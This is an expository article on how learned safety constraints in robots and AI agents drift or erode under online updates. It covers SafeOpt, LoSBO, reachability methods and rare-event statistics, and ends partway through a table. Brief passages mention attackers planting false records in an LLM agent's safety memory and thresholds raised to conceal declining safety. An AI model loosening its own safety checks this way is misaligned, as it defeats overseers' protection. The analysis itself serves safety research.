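# Drift and erosion in safety constraints that are learned and updated online

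## What is a learned safety constraint, and what would count as its erosion?

A learned safety constraint is a rule, estimated from data, that determines which actions an automated system may take. Engineers use such rules when nobody can list every forbidden action in advance, as with robots that work among people, industrial plants, and software agents with access to private files. Some of these systems keep revising the rule from their own experience after deployment. These revisions can make an overly strict rule more useful. They can also erode the rule, which roughly means that it gradually becomes looser than it should be without anyone having decided to loosen it.

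A warehouse robot, for example, might carry bins through aisles where people also walk and have to learn how fast it may pass them. Its *policy* maps sensor readings to an action, here a speed and a path. A *reward* scores its work, such as one point per delivered bin. A separate *cost* scores danger. It is 1 for each pass so fast and so close that the robot could not have stopped if the person had stepped sideways, and 0 for any other pass. The *constraint* uses an estimate of that cost to permit or forbid each proposed pass. At a distance of one metre, it might permit 0.8 metres per second and forbid 1.4. The *safe set* is everything the constraint permits. Every night the software refits the estimate to the day's passes. This is an *online update*, a revision of the constraint or the policy based on experience during operation.

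The robot is invented, but its parts exist. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) combined fleet-management software with learned control barrier functions, which define a region of states that a robot must not leave. They tested the combination on robots moving among pedestrians. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) has a monitor that predicts from raw 3D scans where a collision could happen and switches the arm between normal speed, reduced speed and a protective stop.

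### A limit on average harm

Researchers usually formalise the robot's problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, for which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite Altman's work of 1999. In a Markov decision process, a system in some state takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state whose probability depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version attaches a cost to each step as well, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays at or below a limit *d*:

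$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

The limit applies to an average, so it can allow many dangerous passes in a single shift. Ignoring discounting, if the robot may cause 0.1 dangerous passes per shift, it complies even with ninety-nine clean shifts and ten dangerous passes in the hundredth. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about chemical plants, where the guarantee is statistical and does not rule out single violations. If costs cannot be negative, setting the limit to zero turns this "soft" constraint into a "hard" one,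 as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations. Some require safety at every step with probability one, and some let the limit vary over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

Many algorithms handle the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward. They maximise *r* − λ*c*, where the penalty weight λ sets how heavily danger counts against reward. Passing close to a picker to save four seconds increases this total only if λ is low enough.

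In the textbook problem, the designer supplies the cost *c* and the limit *d*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats the case where both are unknown and the system has to learn a substitute cost, ĉ, from people's judgements. An algorithm can then satisfy the estimated limit while breaking the true one.

### The forms a learned constraint takes

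The simplest learned safety constraint is a classifier that scores each proposed action for danger and refuses those above a threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies such filters, which hand control to a backup policy whenever they refuse an action. A filter can err by *false admission*, permitting an unsafe action, or by *false block*, forbidding a safe one. Where the classifier cannot distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones, reducing one error increases the other. Mootz and colleagues prove this for a filter that makes one decision per group of similar cases. To admit no recorded hazard, such a filter must refuse every safe action that shares a group with one.

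The threshold is set using held-out unsafe actions. With 199 of these and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest danger score, and the probability that a new unsafe action scores below it and is missed is at most 5 per cent. The proof requires that the scoring function was fixed before the held-out cases were collected and has not changed since, and that new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as those cases. An online update changes the scoring function, so the old guarantee no longer applies and someone has to recalibrate the threshold.

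A learned cost function outputs a number rather than a label like the classifier's. Li and colleagues fit one to the judgments of annotators, who choose the safer of two recorded runs and also mark individual runs as safe or unsafe. Comparisons determine the order of the runs well but their actual costs poorly. Suppose nine runs in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 50, because one collision leads to the next. The true average is 5. A model that ranks all ten correctly but assigns the worst a cost of 5 reports an average of 0.5, so under a limit of 1 it passes a policy that should fail. According to Li and colleagues, the standard preference model tends to make this mistake because it infers symmetric cost distributions, while the real ones have a long tail of very high costs.

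Other designs keep an explicit safe set with confidence bounds. The system estimates how safe each setting is and how uncertain that estimate is, and it tries a new setting only if the pessimistic end of the estimate meets the safety threshold. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes quadrotor experiments that used this method to choose trial settings, and later work that also checked whether the robot could get back from wherever a trial took it.

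A system can also learn a constraint by watching people who already respect it. This field is called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, and Liu and colleagues explain its central loop with a grid world. The learner first finds the shortest path to the goal. The expert took a longer one, so the learner marks as forbidden the squares on its own path that the expert avoided, plans again, and repeats until its route matches the expert's. The inference is uncertain because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour, so most methods assume that the reward is known. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. They learn a local model of how the system moves, then generate variations on the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. They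 use these as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour, reasoning that a good expert would otherwise have taken them. In the warehouse, the learner could infer a speed limit near the packing tables because skilled drivers slow down there, but that limit would be wrong if the drivers slow down to chat.

Agents built on language models often keep their constraints as text. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the underlying safety filter unchanged and adds a memory of short written policies, each labelled "allow" or "refuse", which the system derives from users' reports of mistakes. One such policy allows sharing public information, even by professionals in confidential roles. Kim and colleagues worry about permissive policies backed by little evidence, so the system counts the cases that supported and contradicted each policy, and consults a broad policy only if a cautious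 estimate of its reliability is high enough. If that estimate is the 5 per cent quantile, a policy with no contradictions scores 0.22 after one confirmation and 0.87 after twenty, although its raw accuracy is 100 per cent in both cases.

### The loop between constraint and data

In all these forms, the constraint filters the actions, the permitted actions produce data, and the data are used to revise the constraint. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabletop robot in which each step of this loop is easy to follow. A small model selects the rules that apply to the scene from a store of written safety rules. A planner proposes actions under these rules, and an inspector model passes or fails the plan. The robot runs only plans that pass, and it calls for a human after three failures. When the inspector fails a plan,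 it also rewrites the list of applicable rules. If a reviewer model approves the rewritten list, the list is used to retrain the rule selector and the inspector, and any new rule enters the store. Rules that the selector chose but the inspector struck out become negative examples. The loop can therefore tighten or loosen the constraint. If the inspector adds a missing rule, the robot is more careful next time. If the inspector wrongly strikes out a needed rule and the reviewer misses the error, the selector is trained to leave that rule out again.

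The data in such a loop are one-sided because a blocked action has no outcome. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) lists bank lending, spam detection and motion planning for self-driving cars as other cases where a model's past predictions bias the sample that trains its successor. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use an example in a proof to show how far this can go. In terms of lending, their main application, all the applicants would repay, but the current model rejects a group that makes up nine-tenths of them. If everyone's outcomes were available, retraining would set the model's single parameter to zero, where it accepts everybody. With outcomes from only the accepted tenth, retraining moves the parameter to the opposite end of its range, even though the population has not changed.

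The error in that example is excess caution. A lender who refuses good customers never finds out that they would have repaid, and a robot that never passes at 1.4 metres per second never learns whether it could do so safely. One-sided data alone seem to preserve false blocks. False admissions do produce data that should correct them, but most dangerous passes end with nobody hurt. If the nightly update labels each pass by its outcome, a lucky pass enters the training set as a safe one. The loop therefore does not determine which way a constraint will move.

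### A measure of erosion

*Drift* is any unintended change in a constraint over successive updates, in either direction. *Erosion* is drift that lets through more unsafe actions than before, with no matching fall in the real danger. To measure it, one needs a *frozen reference set*, a fixed collection of labelled test cases that never enters training. Let *U* be the unsafe cases in the set and *C*ₜ the constraint after update *t*. The false-admission rate is then

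$$\mathrm{FA}_t=\frac{\text{number of cases in } U \text{ that } C_t \text{ permits}}{\text{number of cases in } U}$$

and a constraint has eroded if this rate has risen by more than chance would explain while the unsafe cases are still as dangerous as they were. Suppose the robot's set holds 400 unsafe passes. The first version permits 8 of them, or 2 per cent, and the thirtieth permits 28, or 7 per cent. Because both versions judged the same passes, an engineer can pull out the ones that changed sides and look for what they have in common, perhaps that they all happened at blind corners.

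The measure works for any constraint that accepts or rejects individual cases, whether it is a classifier or a page of written rules. A limit on average cost applies to whole policies, so the cases must be recorded runs. A false admission is then a run that breaks the true limit but that the learned cost scores as acceptable.

How the test cases are labelled matters as much as how many there are. Labels that record only whether someone got hurt would make the measure depend on luck again. Mootz and colleagues avoid this by labelling an action a hazard if the backup policy could no longer keep the system from failing after it. They compute this offline by running the backup policy forward. The test set also needs protection from the system under test. Zhou and colleagues put their independent evaluator where the improvement procedure cannot read it, train on it or modify it. They add that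 extending the test set changes what the scores measure, so earlier versions of the system must either be tested on the new set or be compared on a fixed subset.

The false-block rate should be measured alongside the false-admission rate, because a constraint that forbids everything has a perfect false-admission rate. It also helps to tell erosion from *justified relaxation*, in which a constraint permits more because the system has learned more. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method that aims for justified relaxation. The user picks a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the method infers a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The constraint is very strict when there are few demonstrations, but can loosen at the same confidence level as more are added. As it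 loosens, false blocks on the reference set should fall while false admissions stay low.

Updating a constraint online can improve both safety and usefulness. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents through 1,024 tasks with a safety layer that revised itself using feedback from earlier tasks. The rate of unsafe outcomes was 14.0 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent when the same layer was held static, and the task success rate was 76.1 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent. These are outcome rates on a stream of tasks and do not measure false admission on a frozen set, but they show that online revision does not necessarily make a constraint worse.

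A constraint can also relax after the danger has actually fallen. If the robot gets better brakes, some passes that were labeled unsafe are now safe. Someone should relabel them and score the old and new versions of the constraint again.

Conditions can also change while the constraint stays the same. If the warehouse lays a smoother floor, braking distances grow and a previously safe speed becomes dangerous. The robot is less safe, but its constraint has not eroded, and its score on the frozen set stays flat because the labels describe the old floor. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues want old safety labels to be reassessed against current conditions, and fixed and updated systems to be compared under both stable and drifting conditions. Deliberately moving the boundary as the surroundings change is not drift. For example, the systems in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured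 Policy Composition* (2026) recompute their limits as obstacles approach.

A policy can also change while the constraint stays fixed. The robot may learn that 0.8 metres per second is always allowed at one metre and start to make every pass at exactly that speed and distance, so the constraint's few errors matter far more often. Near misses then increase, although the false-admission rate does not. A policy may also propose increasingly dangerous actions and rely on the filter to stop them. Logs that record only what the robot did can hide this, so Zhou and colleagues ask for proposed and executed actions to be shown separately. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses a related term, "constraint drift", for groups of language-model agents in which a rule remains in the prompt but no longer governs what the agents do.

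Deliberate attacks are harder to distinguish from erosion by measurement. An attacker who plants false records in an agent's memory, one of the risks that *ExpGuard* (2026) addresses, can raise the false-admission rate just as erosion does. The two differ only in cause, because erosion does not require an adversary.

A learned safety constraint can loosen in four ways. The estimate of danger can fall, as happens when a learned cost misses the long tail. The threshold can move, and Zhou and colleagues warn that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. The penalty weight λ can fall, which relaxes the limit if the system enforces it only through that penalty. The stored record can also change. In *Membrane* (2026), a safety memory for language-model agents, a planning model decides after an interaction whether to create, update or delete an entry,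 or leave the memory unchanged.

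## When can a safe set grow from experience without becoming unsafe?

A safe set may grow because its constraints have eroded or because the system has learned that more is safe. The best worked-out example of the second kind of growth is SafeOpt, an algorithm that enlarges a safe set one trial at a time. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt and tested it on movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation. Engineers have since used variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulators. There is a proof that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, but it holds only under assumptions about the function SafeOpt explores, and at least one of them is very hard to check.

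### How SafeOpt admits a new setting

SafeOpt searches for the highest value of an unknown function *f* over a range of settings, such as speeds or controller gains. Each trial of a setting *x* returns *f*(*x*) plus measurement noise. No trial may use a setting where *f*(*x*) is below a threshold *h*. In the original version, *f* measures both performance and safety, while later versions use separate functions for safety.

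For the warehouse robot, *x* could be the speed at which it passes a person one metre away, and *f* the room it would have had left if the person had stepped sideways and the robot had braked. The threshold is then zero. Because *f* is a graded measurement, a pass with two centimetres to spare counts as worse than a pass with twenty, although both end well. Much of SafeOpt's strength comes from this grading, so SafeOpt does not help where the only signal is whether an accident happened.

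The search starts from at least one setting that the operator knows to be safe. The algorithm models *f* with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* determines how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. After a few trials, the model gives every setting an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the settings already tried and large far from them. SafeOpt takes the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β is a confidence factor, and intersects it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so the bounds never widen.

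The rule for admitting new settings uses the lower end of that interval, ℓ, and a bound *L* on how steeply *f* can change, known as a Lipschitz constant:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\cup\{x:\ \ell_t(x_s)-L\,d(x_s,x)\ge h\ \text{ for some } x_s\in S_{t-1}\}$$

Here *S*ₜ is the safe set after update *t*, and *d* is the distance between two settings. Suppose the threshold is 0, a trial returns 1.0, and the noise is at most 0.1. The true value is then at least 0.9. If *f* can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 units is safe. If *f* is a robot's spare room in decimetres and each unit of distance is 0.1 metres per second of speed, a robot that took this measurement at 0.8 metres per second may now go up to 0.98 metres per second.

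But if the true slope can be 1.0, the measurement justified a distance of only 0.9, or a top speed of 0.89. At 0.98, the robot could stop nine centimetres too late, and the measurement itself would not have revealed the mistake.

At the far edge of the new set, the guaranteed safety margin is exactly zero. The robot cannot add speeds beyond that edge until it has tried speeds closer to it and measured the margin there. Even in a long series of expansions, each one therefore relies on a lower bound that comes from data, rather than on earlier guesses.

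SafeOpt chooses its next trial only from settings already in the safe set. A setting is a candidate if it might be the best one, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. It is also a candidate if it might enlarge the set, because a result at the top of its interval would add a new setting. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest interval.

If the intervals contain *f* at every setting and in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, then the probability that the whole run contains no unsafe trial is also at least 1 − δ. With δ at 0.01, a run has at most a 1% chance of containing an unsafe trial, however many updates it makes. Sui and colleagues also prove that the search approaches the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point, though it cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap.

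Everything now depends on β. A valid choice is

$$\beta_t = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\det\big(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\big)\Big)}$$

where *R* limits the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, *I* is the identity matrix, and *K*ₜ holds the kernel's similarities between the settings tried so far. The difficult term is *B*, an upper bound on the norm of *f* in the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, the space of functions that the kernel generates. For a function that is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f=\sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. Roughly speaking, tall or rapid swings make it large, so *B* works as an assumption about smoothness.

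### What a wrong smoothness bound does

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt had set β to a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, instead of a valid value, because the usual formulas gave intervals too wide to work with. The safety proof no longer applies with such a constant, and they wanted to know whether using one also causes harm.

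They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements, fitted the Gaussian process to each set and checked whether the interval with a factor of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the interval missed part of the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the factor must have worked well for many functions and badly for others.

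They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on a single function, from random safe starting points. With the fixed factor of 2, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With the valid formula and the correct norm, no runs did, though a δ of 0.01 would have allowed about 100. When they kept the valid formula but assumed a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

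These figures match the worst of the 100 functions in the full comparison, where the average is milder. The last row of that comparison shows LoSBO, a variant that Fiedler and colleagues propose. Final performance is how far the recommended setting got from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

| Rule for the safe set (true norm 10) | Runs that never began exploring | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst function | Final performance |
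|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed factor 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average of 0.859 per cent is within the 1 per cent that δ allows. This is not very reassuring, because the guarantee should hold for each function separately and an operator has only one function. A poorly chosen kernel can also make the smoothness assumption wrong. SafeOpt again tried unsafe settings when Fiedler and colleagues set the kernel's length scale (the distance over which values stay similar) four times too long.

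Overestimating the norm is safe but can stop the search. The factor β is never smaller than *B*, so a larger *B* lowers the lower bound. For a setting with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, ignoring the noise term, a *B* of 2.5 gives a lower bound of 0.75, and a slope of 0.5 then admits everything within 1.5 units. If *B* is 10, the lower bound is 0 and nothing new qualifies. Repeating the trial narrows the interval only slowly, and most real applications allow few trials. Even with the correct norm, 30 per cent of runs never started exploring, and doubling the norm raised that to 68 per cent.

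Like the overcautious lender, a stalled search never collects the data that would correct it. The obvious remedy for an engineer is to lower *B* until the system starts to move. The engineer would find no reason to avoid this in the performance column, because the runs that assumed a norm of 2.5 did better than those that assumed the true norm.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that it is currently impossible to work out *B* from what engineers know about their machines. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but nobody knows how to get a number for it from facts about a robot arm.

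### Replacing the assumption with a slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, keeps the Gaussian process but takes it out of the safety decision. It admits a setting *x* if

$$y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\ge h$$

where *y*ₜ₋₁ is the latest measurement, *x*ₜ₋₁ the setting that produced it, and *E* the largest possible noise. This is the arithmetic of the robot example. The proof takes two steps: the true value at the tried setting is at least *y* − *E*, and moving a distance *d* can lower it by at most *Ld*. If both bounds are right, no trial is ever unsafe, with no δ attached.

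The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to try next. A poor model can waste trials but cannot add an unsafe setting to the safe set, so the engineer can tune β freely. That freedom probably explains why LoSBO performed best in the comparison. It used the same optimistic factor of 2 that had caused violations in SafeOpt, but here it caused none.

The zero violations are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the proof guarantees them when *L* and *E* are right, and the experiments were set up so that they were. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope from the test function itself and added 10 per cent to get *L*, then set *E* to twice the true noise limit. Nobody can do this with an unknown function, and estimating the slope from trials does not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

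Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking the slope from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. This seems a real but limited improvement, because an engineer can estimate how much braking distance a robot might gain per tenth of a metre per second on a dusty floor, and others can dispute the estimate and show it to be wrong. It is hard to imagine a similar argument about a norm in a function space. However, there is no proof that LoSBO explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck in some unusual cases. Like SafeOpt, it searches a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, drops the grid and keeps the safety proof.

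### Estimating smoothness from the trials

Other researchers have tried to learn *B* from data, but finite data give only a lower bound. One can compute the norm of the smoothest function that passes through all the measurements, and the true function's norm is at least that large. It may be much larger, because the function could dip sharply between two trials without affecting either measurement. Any upper bound therefore needs an assumption about how the function behaves between measurements.

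In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) use a neural network to estimate the norm, then compare the estimate with the norms of random functions that fit the same measurements. They accept the estimate if it exceeds the random functions' average norm by a statistical margin. In a toy example with a true norm of 1, the estimate fell from 5.71 after 5 samples to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the method became less cautious with more data. The argument assumes that the true norm is no larger than the random functions' long-run average. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, especially rough ones with few samples, and they leave a proof of safety to future work.

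*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provided that proof. Its method generates 1,000 random functions through the data, sorts them by norm and takes a value near the top. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. Functions are often roughest where they are unsafe, so a single norm for the whole space would restrict the search more than necessary in the smooth parts.

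Their proof assumes that the true function's norm is one more random draw from the distribution that produced the artificial ones. They acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about *f*, since the true function is fixed and nobody can sample from whatever process produced it. Even under this assumption, the guarantee is loose. With the parameters in their experiments, it gives, with 99 per cent confidence, a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, that a whole run is safe.

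The method did better than that in tests. It underestimated the norm on 2 of 200 artificial functions, although these were generated in much the same way as the random functions, which favours the assumption. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when given a bound of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time when given a bound of 25. The new method found the best setting without trying unsafe ones. It also had no violations on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander that SafeOpt crashed when given a low bound. It had none in 30 trials on a real pendulum either, though so few trials cannot rule out a rare failure.

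*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) instead estimates the true norm by extrapolation. As measurements get denser, the norm of the smoothest function that fits them rises towards the true norm, and for certain common kernels there is theory for how fast the gap closes. The method fits that curve and extrapolates from it. For one sine wave with a true norm of 21.192, the direct estimate was 21.190, slightly too low, and the estimated upper bound was 21.288. In the 16 cases where the true norm was available for comparison, the estimated upper bound fell below it once, by less than 0.0001.

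This is the most accurate of the three methods but the least suited to safe exploration. It needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid over the whole range, up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and if the whole range can be measured safely, SafeOpt is unnecessary. The method suits tasks such as checking a fast approximation of an existing controller, which Wenzel and colleagues demonstrate on a simulated chemical reactor. It also assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the extrapolation from finitely many points remains partly heuristic.

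### A set that never shrinks

The admission rules in SafeOpt and LoSBO add settings to the safe set but never remove them. This is correct when the environment doesn't change, because a speed of 0.9 metres per second that left enough room yesterday still does today, whatever a new measurement shows. The one drawback is that in the small fraction of runs where an unsafe setting is admitted, it stays in the set even if a later trial measures a value below the threshold.

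The proof's first step assumes that a setting that was safe yesterday is still safe, which fails when conditions change, such as when the warehouse floor becomes smoother. SafeOpt also keeps adding new speeds based on measurements from the old floor, so its set can keep growing while the truly safe region shrinks.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska et al., 2024) addresses this with an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. Its kernel covers time as well as settings, so old measurements count for less. The algorithm also uses a bound on how much *f* can change from one step to the next. At every step it widens its old intervals by that amount, and it subtracts the same amount again as a margin before it admits a setting.

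When *f* can change over time, a measurement certifies settings as safe only for a limited time. With the earlier lower bound of 0.9 and slope of 0.5, if *f* can change by up to 0.2 per step, the measurement certifies settings within (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.4 units. Without a new measurement, this distance falls to 1.0 after one step, then to 0.6 and 0.2. At the fourth step, even the measured setting is no longer certified as safe. TVSafeOpt stops if no settings remain in the safe set.

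Li and colleagues first compared the two algorithms on an artificial problem in which the safe region slides back and forth every 50 steps. At steps 30 and 170, when their shared starting point was unsafe, SafeOpt still listed it as safe but TVSafeOpt had removed it. In a more realistic study of three gas compressors with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. They also covered 40.0 per cent less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best achievable performance was 74.9 per cent larger.

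The theorem guarantees no violations with high probability, which is a stronger claim than "fewer" violations. It needs correct bounds on how fast *f* changes across settings and over time. Li and colleagues find such bounds hard to estimate, and offer a practical version that admits any setting whose lower confidence bound is not negative. The difficulty with *L* therefore also applies to the bound on change over time. A bound on gradual wear may be reasonable for a compressor, but a part that breaks suddenly would violate it.

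### Recomputing the set from scratch

Reachability methods derive the safe set from a model of how the system moves, so changing the model changes the set. They look for every state from which a controller can keep the system within its limits forever, even under the worst disturbances, such as wind, within some bound. A *value function* assigns each state the worst violation that would occur under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The safe set contains the states where this value is zero or less, and more negative values mean a larger safety margin.

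In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) let a simulated quadcopter learn a bound on the wind as it flew. They first allowed for disturbances of up to 0.3 metres per second squared in either direction, then switched on a simulated fan that pushed the drone ten times as hard near the ground. Once a measurement fell outside the learned bound, the drone retreated to a smaller set with a wider safety margin and stayed there while the software collected data, refitted the wind model and recomputed the safe set. The new model showed that the wind was blowing upwards and helping the drone stay off the ground, so the set expanded again and the drone could return to its low path.

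Here the set expanded because the estimate of the danger had changed, not because flying low had been permitted earlier. The approach also produced some false blocks, because noisy wind measurements sometimes made the set contract when nothing had happened.

Speed has been the main obstacle, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. Herbert and colleagues split the problem into smaller parts, started each calculation from the previous answer and refined a coarse grid step by step. For a drone that moves only up and down, an update after the wind changed took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. For a model with ten variables, which is too large to calculate directly, it took about 3.3 minutes. During those minutes the drone relies on its smaller set, which protects it only if the wind there stays within the old bound. These results come from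 simulations in which the drone had accurate readings of its own position.

The new set's safety also depends on the new wind bound. The software predicts the wind at each height from wind the drone has already encountered, and sets the bound at three standard deviations around that prediction. A rare gust may fall far outside the bound, and the set will shrink only after the gust arrives.

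## Why does a clean record say so little about a rare danger?

SafeOpt can enlarge its safe set reliably because each trial measures how far the system was from the safety limit. Many systems record only whether an accident happened. When accidents are rare, a sound constraint and a badly eroded one can both produce thousands of trials without an accident, so the record provides little basis for an update to distinguish between them.

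### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of an accident, independently of the others. The probability of *n* clean trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

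If the warehouse robot makes 3,000 passes without an accident, the record supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the risk of an accident per pass, but no lower. A robot with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would produce such a record about one time in twenty, and a robot with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would do so about 74 per cent of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). So if the warehouse can accept a risk of only 1 in 100,000, a robot with ten times that risk would still pass this test about three times in four.

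For very rare accidents, the accident-free record needed to demonstrate safety becomes impractically long. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no worse than the average American driver.

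The bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate of the danger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper 95 per cent bounds out of caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the robot has made 3,000 clean passes at one speed and 300 at another. The bounds are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so software that picks the speed with the lower bound will pick the one the robot has used more, even if the other is safer.

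Bishop and colleagues show how much confidence in a system depends on what engineers usually know about it before it runs. In their method, an assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. After a clean record, an assessor who started at 92 per cent can be 95 per cent confident of no accident over five times as many trials as the record contains. One who started at 7 per cent can be that confident over only 4 per cent as many, so 1,000 clean trials would support just 40 more. Prior confidence can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software turned out to have a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

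### Evidence from inside the old boundary

These calculations assume that the danger per trial stays the same, but loosening a constraint changes which trials take place. If only 30 of the robot's 3,000 clean passes were at 0.9 metres per second, the bound for that speed is about 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000. If none were, the record gives no bound for that speed, and an engineer needs an assumption that connects it to the speeds that were tested, such as the limit on slope that LoSBO uses.

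Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much support an old record provides when such an assumption is available but uncertain. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through the winter without failing and now faces summer, when there are fewer hazardous situations. The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 per cent confident in advance that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable beliefs that fit these figures, 1,000 clean winter scenarios support the claim as strongly as about 120 clean summer ones. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it does not remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

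That move was probably to easier conditions. A robot that starts to pass people faster probably faces harder ones, so its old record should count for even less.

### A ratchet

In a simple model, a system still loosens its constraint in response to clean records. The danger starts at 1 in 100,000 per trial and doubles with each loosening, which happens after every 1,000 clean trials.

| Stage | Danger per trial | Chance that this stage is clean | Chance that all stages so far are clean |
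|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 25,000 | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 12,500 | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 6,250 | 85.2% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 1 in 3,125 | 72.6% | 53.3% |
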